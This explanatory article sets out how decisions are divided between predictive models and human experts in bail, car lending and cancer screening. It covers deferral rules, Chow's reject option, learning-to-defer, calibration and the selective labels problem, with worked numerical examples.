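# Deferral between humans and AI: who should make the final decision in bail, lending and medicine

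## What deferral is, and four ways to divide a decision

Deferral divides decisions between a predictive model and a person. The model decides some cases on its own and leaves the rest to the person. A deferral rule assigns each case to one or the other. Many car lenders already work this way. So do online platforms, where software usually catches the obviously forbidden posts and human moderators take the ambiguous ones (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026, *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*). Criminal courts, by contrast, mostly show the judge a risk score and leave the whole decision to the judge.

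The model can be simple. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on judges and risk scores, found that most instruments now in use are older statistical formulas and that few use machine learning.

### A bail hearing, a loan application and a mammogram

In bail, lending and medicine, a "positive" prediction is a prediction of something bad: the defendant will miss court or commit a crime, the borrower will default, or the scan shows cancer. A false positive is a positive prediction that turns out to be wrong, and a false negative is a failure to predict a bad outcome that is real.

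After an arrest, a judge must decide whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. Many US states use algorithms to estimate the risk, as McKay reports in *Who decides?* (2025). The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is among the best known. APPR's *How the PSA Works*, a guide for courts that use the tool, lists nine factors, such as age at arrest, pending charges, past convictions and missed court dates. The PSA uses these factors to predict three outcomes: a missed hearing, a new arrest and a new violent arrest. The first two predictions are given as scores from 1 to 6, and the third as a yes-or-no flag. In a sample from Fresno County, California, about 15 in 100 people with a score of 2 for new arrests would be arrested again before trial.

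The judge makes the final decision. If the judge acts on a false positive, someone who would have come back to court sits in jail, which harms that person and their family. Acting on a false negative harms a victim or the court, and the judge may have to answer for the release. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found signs that a lenient recommendation makes judges more lenient partly because it shields them from blame.

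Suppose a car buyer asks for a loan of about $31,000, the average in the US data that Khoei (2025) analysed in *When Models Fail*. The lender wants to know whether the buyer will default, as 4.7% of borrowers in that data did within three years. Software evaluates the application first, and a human may then review it, depending on the lender and the case. A false positive means the lender refuses someone who would have repaid the loan, and loses the interest. A false negative means it lends to someone who defaults. The lender then loses much of the money it lent, and the borrower may lose the car.

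British screening has used two human readers to decide whether each mammogram shows cancer. A trial of 700,000 women at 30 sites is now testing whether software can replace the second reader (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*). A false positive worries a healthy woman and takes up clinic time with more tests, while a false negative leaves a cancer to grow. *AI Reads First* (Blackstone, 2026) puts the cost of two years of care for an insured American woman at about $97,000 if doctors find the cancer at stage I or II, and $183,000 at stage IV.

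In cancer screening, the same woman bears most of the harm from either kind of error, so in principle she could say how many false alarms she would accept to avoid one missed cancer. Nobody at a bail hearing is in that position, because wrongful detention harms the defendant and wrongful release harms someone else.

### Four arrangements

An institution with a model and a professional at its disposal can divide the work in four basic ways.

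| Arrangement | Who makes the final decision | Who chooses the decider | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | The human, in every case | The institution, once for all cases | A bank whose staff review every car loan |
| Model alone | The model, in every case | The institution, once for all cases | A lender that automates every approval and refusal |
| Advice | The human, after seeing the model's output | The institution, once for all cases | A judge who receives a PSA score |
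| Deferral | The model in some cases, the human in the others | A deferral rule, case by case | A lender whose software forwards unclear applications to an analyst |

The American car loan market has examples of three of these arrangements. In Khoei's data, Fifth Third Bank relied only on human underwriters, while Capital One and CarMax automated almost everything. Nissan's finance arm was in between, with people underwriting more than half of its loans. At mixed lenders like this, the software approves an application, rejects it or forwards it to a credit analyst. It forwards applications whose terms fall outside the limits for automatic approval, and those with incomplete or inconsistent data, such as a social security number that does not match the address. This is deferral rather than advice because the analyst makes an independent judgement, without a full view of the factors behind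 the software's output.

A deferral rule can treat the two possible answers differently. For mortgages insured by the US Federal Housing Administration, the *TOTAL Scorecard* from the federal housing department (HUD) returns either "Accept" or "Refer", and never refuses a loan automatically. An accepted loan skips manual underwriting, with some exceptions, and a referred one must go to a human underwriter. HUD also forbids lenders to accept or deny a loan on the scorecard's assessment alone, so even an "Accept" is not a final decision by the model.

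Deferral differs from an override, in which a human who receives the model's recommendation makes a final decision against it. *AI, Meet Human* (Punzi, Pellungrini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the difference with a dermatologist who checks skin images for melanoma. Under human oversight, the dermatologist sees the image and the model's prediction, then accepts or rejects the prediction. Under deferral, an "orchestrator" gives each image to either the model or the dermatologist, and whichever receives it decides alone. The deferral rule can use only what the system has recorded, whereas a dermatologist overseeing the model can also reject a prediction because of an unrecorded remark by the patient.

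A less common design, which Nalisnick and colleagues call combination, uses a formula to merge the human's answer with the model's. Astronomers have found supernovae this way, by combining volunteers' classifications with a neural network's.

### What "a human in the loop" can mean

The phrase covers both advice and deferral, which can perform quite differently with the same people and model. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi separate three questions that writers on risk scores often treat as one: how well the model predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better once they have it. A model can predict better than judges and still not improve their decisions, because they ignore it or follow it in the wrong cases.

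Lending and bail each offer a finding that is easy to overgeneralise. *Rise of the Machines*, a randomised experiment in car lending, found lower default rates under algorithmic underwriting than under human underwriting. It compared the model alone with humans alone, and some split of the applications between them might have done better than either. In bail, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, found that 90% of the judges studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Those judges chose which cases to override, so the result may not hold for cases that a deferral rule chose for them.

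*Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a direct comparison between deferring to a model and only showing people its predictions. In the experiment, 545 people classified 20 items each, either emails (honest or fraudulent) or noisy photographs. For some participants, an algorithm chose the items on which they would see a model's prediction. These participants gave every final answer themselves, and on emails they were right 82% of the time. The researchers then rescored the same sessions, changing only who had the final word. They counted the model's prediction on the chosen items and the human's answer on the others, which amounts to deferral. Accuracy rose to 85% on emails. On photographs it went from 80% to 82%, a difference that could be chance. These gaps are small and come from an after-the-fact calculation, and results from classifying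 emails may not carry over to medicine.

Advice can also make people less accurate. In earlier data that the same researchers used, showing people the model's prediction on every email lowered their accuracy from about 79% to 76%. But on photographs, accuracy rose from 77% to 85% when the model offered a short list of likely labels.

### From a probability to a decision

A model usually outputs a probability, such as a 4% chance that an applicant will default. To turn this into a yes-or-no prediction, someone must set a threshold, the probability above which the answer counts as yes. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call this choice normative because a court cannot determine from data alone whether a 20% risk of reoffending is high. A lower threshold flags more of the people who would reoffend, but also more of those who would not.

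The threshold should depend on the loss, which is how heavily the designer weighs each kind of error. Suppose a lender loses $10,000 on a default and forgoes $1,000 in profit when it turns away a good borrower. If p is the probability of default, approval costs $10,000 × p on average and refusal costs $1,000 × (1 − p). The two are equal when p is 1/11, or about 9%. The lender should refuse applicants above that threshold, although most of those just above it would have repaid.

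Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its most likely answer. If an applicant has a 20% chance of default, the model's most likely answer is "will repay", with 80% confidence, but this lender should still refuse. A 3% chance of default and a 97% chance both give a confidence of 97%, so high confidence does not mean low risk.

A model is well calibrated when its probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 80% of the events to which it gives an 80% chance occur. A well-calibrated model can still be of little use. One that gave every borrower in Khoei's data the same 4.7% chance of default would be perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't tell risky borrowers from safe ones. Accuracy, the share of predictions that are correct, can mislead in the same way. A model that predicted that nobody would default would be right about 95% of the time, but it would miss every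 default.

Coverage is the share of cases that the model decides without a human. If software approves 600 of 1,000 applications, refuses 150 and forwards 250 to a human, coverage is 75%. When the model only advises, coverage is zero, however much the human relies on its advice.

### Why a mixture might beat both, and why it might not

People use both advice and deferral in the hope of complementarity, which means that human and model together do better than either alone. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making*, by Rastogi, Leqi and colleagues, lists differences that could produce it. People often have information that the model lacks. A doctor sees how ill a patient looks, for example, and a judge talks to the defendant. Models learn from far more cases of one kind than a single professional will see. The person's goal may also differ from what the model predicts, as when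 a banker wants to keep a client and the model predicts only default. In that situation, the two can disagree without either being wrong.

How much deferral can improve accuracy depends on whether the human and the model make the same mistakes. Suppose a doctor and a model each read 80 out of 100 scans correctly. If they misread the same 20, no rule for choosing between them can get more than 80 right. If they never misread the same scan, at least one of them reads each scan correctly, and a perfect deferral rule would get all 100 right. Real rules fall short of that because the choice must be made before anyone knows the correct answer.

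A human and a model can complement each other even when they find the same cases hard. *Human-Algorithm Collaboration* (2022) proved this for systems in which a human uses an algorithm, and it also holds for deferral. Suppose half the cases are easy and half are hard. The human errs on 5% of the easy cases and 20% of the hard ones, and the model errs on 2% and 30%. Overall, the human alone errs on 12.5% of cases and the model alone on 16%. If the model decides the easy cases and the human decides the hard ones, the error rate falls to 11%.

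When the human and the model have different information, the advantage is less straightforward. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with four possible answers, each fixed by two yes-or-no facts. One fact might be a pattern in the patient's vital signs, which only the model sees, and the other something in the patient's spoken history, which only the doctor hears. The model and the doctor can each narrow the four answers to two and must then guess, so each is right half the time. No deferral rule can do better, because whoever gets the case lacks one of the facts. But a doctor who saw the model's prediction, and knew how the model arrived at it, could work out the missing fact and be right every time. So advice can achieve higher accuracy than deferral here, even though enforcing the model's answer did better in the email experiment.

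One habit that keeps people below that ceiling is double-counting, which Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) analyse in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*. For example, a physician reads a test result, then sees a model's output that already reflects it and treats the output as fresh evidence. When the physician and the model share little information, the model's advice still helps. When they share a moderate amount, advice from a weak model makes the physician's decisions worse. When they share a lot, advice is never the best arrangement, and as models improve, the best choice switches directly from the human deciding alone to the model deciding alone. The analysis assumes that people never learn to correct for double-counting, which seems too pessimistic for professionals who get regular feedback.

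Even a careful person is in difficulty if they do not know how good the model is. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, worked out when such a person can be certain of gaining from a model's forecasts. Their condition uses covariance, a measure of how far two quantities move together. In the basic version it is

γ < δ × s

where γ is the largest plausible covariance between the person's errors and the model's, δ is the smallest plausible covariance between the model's forecast and the truth, and s is the share of the variation in the person's own forecasts that is noise. If the errors are unrelated or tend to offset each other, any model with some minimum of known skill will do. The more the two err together, the better the model must be, or the worse the person. On forecasting and social-science benchmarks, Byun and Wilder found that people and language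 models do tend to err together. Prompting the models to look for what others had missed reduced the correlation without reliably removing it.

Private information also creates a problem specific to deferral, because it is a main reason to want a human but the rule has no access to it. If two patients have identical records but one looks far sicker, the rule must still send both to the same decision-maker. Nalisnick and colleagues show that a good rule requires knowing where each party is the better judge, which is impossible when the human's advantage comes from facts outside the system.

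### What a designer has to settle

The designer of a deferral rule must first ask in which cases the human's expected loss is lower than the model's. That takes data on how accurate each of them is, and the data are incomplete. For example, a court never finds out whether a defendant it kept in jail would have returned to court. The designer must still train a rule on these incomplete records. People's past decisions may also be a poor guide, because they may judge differently once the model has taken the easy cases or once they have seen its advice. A rule that lowers the total number of errors can raise the number for one group of people. Someone also has to run the system with limited reviewer hours and a changing population, and check that it still works. Bail courts, lenders and clinics have tried various approaches to these problems, with mixed results. Another question is whether a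 human should make the final decision even where the model would make fewer mistakes.

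## When to defer: comparing the model's expected error with the human's

A deferral rule compares two expected losses for each case, the loss if the model answers and the loss if the case goes to someone else. The oldest version, the reject option, assigns a fixed loss to handing a case over. Later rules instead use the expected loss from the particular human who will decide.

### Withholding an answer at a fixed cost

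The reject option comes from machines that read printed characters. In 1957 C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, worked out when a machine reading numerals on cheques should decline to name a character. In a second paper, in 1970, he analysed how many errors this avoids. Agrawala (1977) reprinted both papers in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*. A rejected character went to what Chow called "exceptional handling", such as a second scan or inspection by a person.

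Suppose an error costs 1, a correct reading costs nothing and a rejection costs t, a number between 0 and 1. If the machine's confidence in its most likely answer is m, giving that answer costs 1 − m on average. Rejecting costs t whatever the character is. The machine should therefore reject when

1 − m > t, which is the same as m < 1 − t

Under Chow's rule, a machine should reject a case when its chance of error exceeds t, the cost of a rejection divided by the cost of an error. If an inspection costs $2 and a misreading costs $50, t is 0.04, so the machine should reject anything it reads with less than 96% confidence. With only two possible answers, the machine's confidence in the likelier one is never below 50%, so rejecting cannot save money on average if a rejection costs more than half as much as an error.

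Rejection has diminishing returns. One of Chow's examples has two classes of item whose measurements follow overlapping bell curves. If the two averages are two standard deviations apart, his formulas give these results:

| Share of cases rejected | Errors, as a share of all cases |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15.9% |
| 10% | 11.5% |
| 33% | 4.5% |
| 52% | 1.8% |

Rejecting the first 10% of cases removes more errors than raising the rejection rate from 33% to 52%. At any threshold t, the next cases rejected have a confidence of about 1 − t, so each extra rejection removes only t errors on average. When t is 0.1, nine out of ten extra rejections discard a correct answer.

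### Unequal errors and the band between two thresholds

Chow noted that misreading a four as an asterisk may do less harm than misreading it as a nine. The general form of the rule accounts for such differences by calculating the expected loss of each possible answer, and of rejection, and choosing the option with the smallest.

Take the lender from the previous section, which loses $10,000 on a default and forgoes $1,000 when it turns away a good borrower. Suppose that referring an application costs a flat $300. If p is the probability of default, the software should refer the application when approval and refusal would both cost more than that:

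10,000 × p > 300 and 1,000 × (1 − p) > 300

The first condition holds when p is above 3%, and the second when p is below 70%. So the software approves applicants below 3%, refuses those above 70% and refers everyone in between. A higher referral cost narrows this band from both ends. When a referral costs about $909, the two thresholds meet at 1/11, the threshold this lender would use if it could not refer anyone.

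When both errors are equally serious, the band is symmetric around 50%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives the example of a rejection cost of 0.2, which produces a band from 20% to 80%. When one error is more serious than the other, the model's confidence is a poor guide to which cases it should refer. The lender's software refers an applicant with a 4% chance of default, despite 96% confidence in repayment, but refuses an applicant with a 75% chance of default outright, with only 75% confidence. The federal mortgage scorecard accepts or refers applicants but never refuses them, so its upper threshold is in effect 100%.

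### Putting the human's own errors in place of the fixed cost

A fixed penalty for deferring is reasonable if a clerk can reread almost any smudged numeral correctly. Judges, loan analysts and doctors also make mistakes, more often on some kinds of case than on others. Chow's method doesn't count a rejected case as an error, but in a bail court someone still has to decide that case and may get it wrong.

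Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, built this into the rule. The designer can adjust the model and the rule for passing cases to the human, but has to take the human as they are. The aim is to minimise the loss of the whole system (their full version also penalises unequal error rates between groups). For each case, let s be 1 if the model passes and 0 if it answers. The system's loss on that case is then

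(1 − s) × model's loss + s × human's loss

and the total is the sum over all cases. Under the reject option, the loss on a case is

(1 − s) × model's loss + s × γ

where γ is the fixed cost of a rejection.

The reject option is a special case of deferral in which the human's loss is the same amount, α, on every case. If each pass also carries a fixed penalty, d, then passing any case adds α + d to the total loss. When the reject option's penalty, γ, equals α + d, the two formulas give the same total for every possible choice of cases to pass, so any choice that minimises one total also minimises the other.

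The simplest case of a constant loss α is a human who never errs, for whom α is zero. The loss of a person who sometimes errs varies from case to case, but the argument still works for expected losses if that person is equally likely to err on every kind of case the model can distinguish.

Madras and colleagues use the example of a model that looks for melanoma to show why deferral should depend on the doctor's accuracy as well as the model's confidence. The model is bad at spotting melanomas without pigment, so under the reject option it passes those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at spotting them, the patient would be better off with the model's uncertain answer. The doctor may also know some diseases so well that the model should defer even when it is fairly confident.

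If deferral depends only on thresholds on the model's score, two patients with the same score get the same deferral decision, even if the doctor is much better at diagnosing one of them. Madras and colleagues describe a simple version of their system that sets two thresholds on the score, and a more flexible version that can also use the features of the case to decide whether to defer.

### The optimal rule

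When all errors cost the same, the best rule is a comparison of two probabilities. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved this for any number of possible answers. Take all the cases that look the same to the model, and call what it sees x. Let m(x) be the probability that the model's preferred answer is right, and h(x) the probability that the human is right. If the model answers, the chance of an error is 1 − m(x). If the human answers, it is 1 − h(x). The overall error rate is just the average over all cases, so picking the smaller number for each x gives the lowest possible total. The system should defer when

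h(x) > m(x)

and can settle ties either way. If each review costs k, measured as a fraction of the cost of an error, the condition becomes

h(x) − k > m(x)

The human may draw on private information, but h(x) is an average over everything the model cannot see.

Nalisnick and colleagues point out that a human needs extra information to outperform an ideal model, one that makes perfect use of x. Suppose a file's data imply a 70% chance of default. Always predicting default for such files is right 70% of the time. An analyst with no other information who predicts default for 90% of them and repayment for the rest is right 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of the time. Any other mixture of answers also falls short of 70%. But a real model that was trained on few examples of some kind of case can be less accurate than a person who has no extra information about the case.

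With unequal costs, comparing accuracy can give the wrong answer. Consider applicants with a 20% chance of default, at the same lender. If the software refuses them all, it is wrong about 80% of them, at an average cost of 0.8 × $1,000 = $800 each. Suppose an analyst would catch half of the future defaulters and wrongly refuse one good applicant in ten. The analyst would be wrong only 18% of the time, but would cost the lender more:

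0.2 × 0.5 × $10,000 + 0.8 × 0.1 × $1,000 = $1,080

On cost alone, the software should refuse these applicants itself rather than defer to the analyst. If the analyst caught 70% of the defaulters, the expected loss would fall to $680, and deferral would save money if a review cost less than $120.

### A thousand loan files

In an invented example, a lender sorts 1,000 applications into three bands by the software's confidence, which is 96% in band A, 80% in band B and 70% in band C. These confidences are well calibrated, and wrongly approving an application costs the lender as much as wrongly rejecting one.

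| Band | Files | Model's errors | Human's errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 550 | 22 (4%) | 44 (8%) |
| B | 250 | 50 (20%) | 30 (12%) |
| C | 200 | 60 (30%) | 70 (35%) |
| All | 1,000 | 132 | 144 |

The files in band C are hard for both the analyst and the model, perhaps because the applicants have almost no credit history. The analyst has an advantage in band B, where the applicants might be self-employed people whose bank statements an analyst can interpret but the model can't.

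| Files that go to the human | Coverage | Errors in A + B + C | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 22 + 50 + 60 | 132 |
| All | 0% | 44 + 30 + 70 | 144 |
| Band C | 80% | 22 + 50 + 70 | 142 |
| Bands B and C | 55% | 22 + 30 + 70 | 122 |
| Band B | 75% | 22 + 30 + 60 | 112 |

Deferring the 200 files on which the model is least confident adds ten errors, and the lender would also have to pay for the reviews. Yet a manager who watched only the model's error rate would think the policy was working, because that rate would drop from 13.2% to 9%, or 72 errors on the 800 files the model still decided.

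The optimal rule sends only band B to the human. No confidence threshold can do this. A threshold of 75% defers band C, and one of 90% defers both B and C. Using the analysts' overall error rate, 14.4%, as the fixed cost in Chow's rule also defers both bands, because the model's error rate is above 14.4% in each. The lender would then make 122 errors, which is fewer than with the model alone but ten more than with the optimal rule, because the analysts' error rate on band C is higher than their average.

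The error counts leave out the cost of reviews. Deferring band B takes 250 reviews and prevents 20 errors, or 0.08 errors per review, so it is worthwhile only if a review costs less than 8% of what an error costs. If an error costs $2,000, the limit is $160 per review. Deferring band A or band C would not be worthwhile even if reviews were free. A lender that considered only deferring B and C together would find that 450 reviews prevented ten errors, and would conclude that a review was worth at most about $44. If reviews cost between $44 and $160, the lender might then give up human review altogether, even though reviewing band B alone would save money. A shortage of reviewers, much like a higher review cost, restricts deferral to the cases where the human's advantage is largest.

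### When the probabilities are wrong

The rule relies on estimates of how likely the model and the human are to be right. If either estimate is inaccurate, cases can go to the wrong decider. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) showed that Chow's rule no longer gives the best balance of errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities contain errors. It proposed a separate threshold for each class. For instance, a model that is overconfident only when it predicts repayment needs a stricter threshold for those predictions than for predictions of default.

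Many errors in the probabilities are harmless because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* points out, Chow's rule depends only on which side of a threshold the probability falls. If the threshold is 80%, the decision is the same whether the true probability is 88% or 96%. If the software reported 99% confidence on the band A loan files instead of 96%, the lender would still be right to leave those files to it.

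Band B is more sensitive to errors in the software's reported confidence. Suppose the software reports 90% confidence there but is right only 80% of the time. The analysts are right 88% of the time, so the rule now leaves band B to the software, and total errors rise from 112 back to 132. The increase depends on the true gap in accuracy between the human and the model, which in band B is eight points on 250 files, or 20 errors. Where their accuracy is nearly equal, a small mistake in the estimates can reverse the decision, but the reversal adds few errors.

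A check on the model's overall calibration may not reveal the problem. Suppose the software's confidence is too high on band B, at 90%, and too low on band C, at 57.5%. Its confidences then imply 22 + 25 + 85 = 132 errors, the same number it actually makes. But the rule would leave B to the software and send C to the analysts, who are right 65% of the time there. That would produce 142 errors, the same as deferring the least confident files.

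Chow proposed a more detailed test. If the probabilities are right, one can calculate the error rate at every threshold from the share of cases the machine rejects, without checking any answers. Comparing this curve with the observed error rates shows how well the assumptions behind the model fit the data. In the example above, the totals agree when the software decides every case. But when the lender sets aside band C, the confidences imply 47 errors on the other 800 files, and the software makes 72.

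Nalisnick and colleagues proved that, ties aside, the estimate of the human's accuracy must also be detailed enough to separate the cases where the human is better from those where the model is. The analysts get 856 of the 1,000 files right, so an estimate of 85.6% for every file would be perfectly calibrated on average, but it would lead the lender to defer both B and C.

They also recommend using the model's output as an input to that estimate, as Madras and colleagues had done. For example, suppose the estimate for the loan files separates out band B but groups A and C together. The analysts are right on 84.8% of those 750 files, which is below the software's 96% on band A but above its 70% on band C, so the rule would wrongly defer C. An estimate that used the software's confidence would distinguish A from C.

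The human's expected error becomes harder to estimate as their expertise becomes more specific. A loan analyst might be excellent at judging restaurants, poor at judging building firms, and excellent again at judging builders with public contracts. The estimate has to capture these differences wherever they change whether the human or the model is better. Nalisnick and colleagues note that, in the extreme, the estimate would contain so much of the human's knowledge that the human might no longer be needed.

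A deferral rule that cannot use the human's private information may lead to more errors than one that can. Suppose a group of patients have identical records, but half of them have a visible symptom that the records leave out. A model is correct for 80% of the patients in each half. A doctor is correct for 95% of those with the symptom and 55% of those without it, or 75% overall. The best available rule therefore leaves the whole group to the model, with an error rate of 20%. If the system could record the symptom, it would send the patients who have it to the doctor, and the error rate would fall to 12.5%. But if the doctor were correct for 95% and 85% of the two halves, recording the symptom would not reduce errors, because the doctor would be the better choice for both.

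### When the cases or the people change

A rule that was optimal last year can fail even if nobody changes it. The mildest cause is a change in the mix of cases. If the lender attracts more self-employed applicants, band B might grow from 250 files to 400. Deferring B remains the best policy as long as the error rates within each band stay the same, but the analysts have 60% more files to review.

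A recession is more serious, because it changes how often people with the same data default. Suppose the software's error rate on band A rises from 4% to 12%, while the analysts, who have noticed local firms closing, err on 10%. The software still reports 96% confidence because it relies on old data that have become a poor guide. The lender therefore lets it decide all 550 files, which results in 11 more errors than if the analysts had decided them.

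The human's accuracy can also change over time. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) extends Mozannar and Sontag's rule to this case, so that the system should defer when the human's current chance of being right is at least as high as the model's. Suppose experienced analysts leave, and their replacements err on 22% of band B instead of 12%. If the lender keeps deferring those files, its total rises to 137 errors, five more than if it had dropped human review. Under the updated rule, the software would decide band B again until the new analysts improved.

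That extension assumes the link between the data and the outcomes stays fixed while the human changes. In a recession with high staff turnover, the model's expected error and the human's could both change at once. A lender that judges its loans by defaults within three years would be slow to notice either change.

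## Measuring who is more accurate when many outcomes are never seen

The loan example in the previous section gave the human's and the model's error rates on each kind of case. Real records seldom contain those rates, because the decision often determines whether anyone learns the right answer. A court finds out whether a defendant would stay out of trouble only if a judge releases them. A lender has no repayment record for an applicant it refused, and a screening clinic has no biopsy for a woman it did not recall. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the records contain the true outcome, or "label", only for cases that were decided one way.

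In bail and lending, outcomes are missing for people judged too risky, so the hidden errors are false positives, such as a refused applicant who would have repaid. In cancer screening, outcomes are missing for women judged healthy, so the hidden errors are missed cancers. Some of these are found later, when symptoms appear.

D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls encountering this problem as a consultant to a microlending company that wanted to compare a model with its loan officers. The company could check cases where the model would have rejected an applicant the officers approved, because those borrowers had either repaid or defaulted, but it had no outcomes for applicants the model would have approved and the officers rejected.

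### How the observed cases mislead

Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and police later rearrest 105 of them, or 15%. A model would also release 700 people, including 100 whom the judges detained. Of the 600 whom both would release, police rearrest 72, or 12%. That rate is three points lower than the judges' rate, but it leaves out the 100 detained defendants, and nobody knows how many of them would have been rearrested if released.

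| Of the 100, number who would be rearrested | Rearrests among the model's 700 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 10.3% |
| 12 | 84 | 12.0% |
| 33 | 105 | 15.0% |
| 60 | 132 | 18.9% |

Scoring the model on the observed cases means assuming that the second row is correct and the 100 are no riskier than the 600. But the judges had some reason to detain the 100, perhaps one that the model could not see. If more than 33 of them would be rearrested if released, the model is worse than the judges.

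Calibration can mislead in the same way. Suppose 200 defendants have identical records, but half seem agitated in court. The judges release the 100 calm ones, and police rearrest 10 of them. The judges detain the other 100, of whom 60 would have been rearrested if released. A model that gives everyone with this record a 10% risk looks perfectly calibrated on the observed cases, but the true rate for all 200 is 35%. This error grows as the judges' private information improves. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) describes the problem as frequently overlooked in research comparing models with people.

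### Comparing judges and model at the same release rate

A judge who releases more people will usually see more rearrests, whatever their skill, so a fair comparison holds the release rate fixed. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, whose 2017 paper D'Amour credits with coining the term "selective labels", proposed comparing decision-makers on their acceptance rate, which in bail is the share of defendants released, and their failure rate, the share of all defendants who are released and then rearrested. Both rates can be observed.

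The model's failure rate is still unknown, but evaluators can estimate it using cases decided by lenient judges. Suppose a court assigns cases at random and its most lenient judge releases 900 of 1,000 defendants. An evaluator ranks those 900 by the model's risk score and counts the 200 with the highest scores as detained. The outcomes of the remaining 700 are all known, and 84 of them were rearrested. A stricter judge released 700 of another 1,000 defendants, and 105 were rearrested, so the model did better at the same release rate.

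This works only if the two judges receive comparable cases. If the lenient judge mostly hears minor charges, the model will look better than it is because its defendants were easier. The method also cannot test a release rate above 90%, because the records contain no outcomes for the remaining defendants.

The calculation also assumes that the model would detain the 100 people whom even the lenient judge detained. If it would in fact release 20 of them, they would replace the 20 riskiest people in the group of 700. Suppose police rearrested five of the people replaced. The model's total would then be between 79 and 99 rearrests, depending on 20 outcomes that nobody saw. The model still does better here, but a less lenient judge would leave more outcomes unseen.

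### Extrapolating to people no judge released

Angelova and colleagues use an estimate in place of the outcomes that are still missing. Their three-step method, which they used to study judges' overrides in a US city, needs many judges and nearly random assignment of cases.

The researchers begin with a cutoff on the algorithm's risk score and look only at defendants at or below it, whom the algorithm would release. Judges differ in how many of these people they release. Suppose that misconduct, meaning a missed hearing or a new arrest, looks like this:

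| Share of these defendants released | Misconduct among those released |
|---|---|
| 70% | 9% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 90% | 11% |
| 100% (no such judge) | 12% (extrapolated) |

The judges see similar defendants, so the rows differ because some judges are willing to release riskier people than others. Extending the line to a 100% release rate gives the misconduct rate if the court released everyone below the cutoff.

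The researchers then match release rates. If 70% of all defendants fall at or below the cutoff, the algorithm would release that 70%, with a misconduct rate of 12%. That rate is the benchmark for a judge who also releases 70% of defendants overall. Moving the cutoff gives benchmarks for stricter and more lenient judges. Finally, the researchers count how many judges do better or worse than their benchmark, allowing for sampling error. A judge who overrides the algorithm only out of a preference for releasing more people will match the benchmark, while a judge who is worse at predicting misconduct will do worse than it.

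The weak point is the extrapolation. In the example, the straight line implies that 21% of the last tenth of defendants would commit misconduct. If every judge can see that these defendants are dangerous, the true figure might be 60%, which would raise the algorithm's rate from 12% to 15.9%. A judge with a rate of 15% would then be better than the algorithm rather than worse. Angelova and colleagues tried straight lines, lines fitted locally, and a version that extrapolates only as far as the most lenient judge and puts bounds on the rest, and got similar results from all three.

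The method also assumes that the researchers know what the judges are trying to achieve. A judge who cares mainly about violence will look unskilled if the measure counts a missed hearing as equally bad. The findings held when the researchers counted only missed hearings, only new crimes or only violent ones, and when they weighted each type of misconduct by its social cost. Standard methods of this kind in effect assume that all judges are equally good at predicting misconduct, but this one does not need to.

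### Randomising who sees the advice

An experiment can avoid extrapolation. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyses trials that randomise whether the judge sees the model's recommendation. The judge makes every final decision, so such trials can be run even where the law forbids a model to decide.

Suppose such a trial has 1,000 cases in each arm. Without advice, judges release 130 people who are then rearrested and 580 who are not. With advice, they release 120 who are rearrested and 600 who are not. The number of false negatives, people released and then rearrested, is 10 lower with advice. Nobody can count the false positives in either arm, because they are people in jail who would not have been rearrested if released.

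The change in their number can still be worked out. Let T be the number of people per 1,000 who would not be rearrested if released. Each of them is either released, which makes a true negative, or detained, which makes a false positive. So in each arm

false positives + true negatives = T

Random allocation makes T the same in both arms, apart from chance, because T depends on the defendants and not on the decisions. So if one arm has 20 more true negatives than the other, it must have 20 fewer false positives.

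| Per 1,000 cases | Without advice | With advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 130 | 120 | −10 |
| True negatives | 580 | 600 | +20 |
| False positives | T − 580 | T − 600 | −20 |
| True positives | 870 − T | 880 − T | +10 |

No count can be negative, so T lies between 600 and 870. Without advice, the number of people detained unnecessarily could be anywhere from 20 to 290. Whatever that number is, advice reduces it by 20 and reduces total errors by 30.

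If a false positive costs ℓ times as much as a false negative, the change in loss is

change in false negatives + ℓ × change in false positives

In this example both kinds of error fall, so advice helps at any value of ℓ. If false negatives had instead risen by 10, advice would help only if a false positive were more than half as bad as a false negative.

D'Amour restates this result in terms of release rates. The change in false positives equals the change in false negatives minus the change in the number released, which here is −10 − 10 = −20. If two systems release equal numbers, the last term is zero, so any reduction in rearrests comes with an equal reduction in unnecessary detentions. This is why it makes sense to compare systems at the same release rate. The model with 84 rearrests instead of 105 also has 21 fewer unnecessary detentions.

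A difference that can be identified may still be estimated imprecisely. With 1,000 cases per arm, the 95% confidence interval around the 30 avoided errors runs from about 92 fewer errors to 32 more. A difference of this size would need over 4,000 cases per arm to be statistically significant. Ben-Michael and colleagues analysed 1,891 cases in their own trial of the PSA in Dane County, Wisconsin, and found no significant effect on the judge's accuracy.

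The argument doesn't restrict how judges decide, so they can use any private information they have. But it requires that the advice affect defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if a judge told a defendant about a high score and the warning changed the defendant's behaviour. Advice in one case must also not influence the judge's decision in the next, which is doubtful if judges learn from the scores. Ben-Michael and colleagues used only first arrests to make this more plausible.

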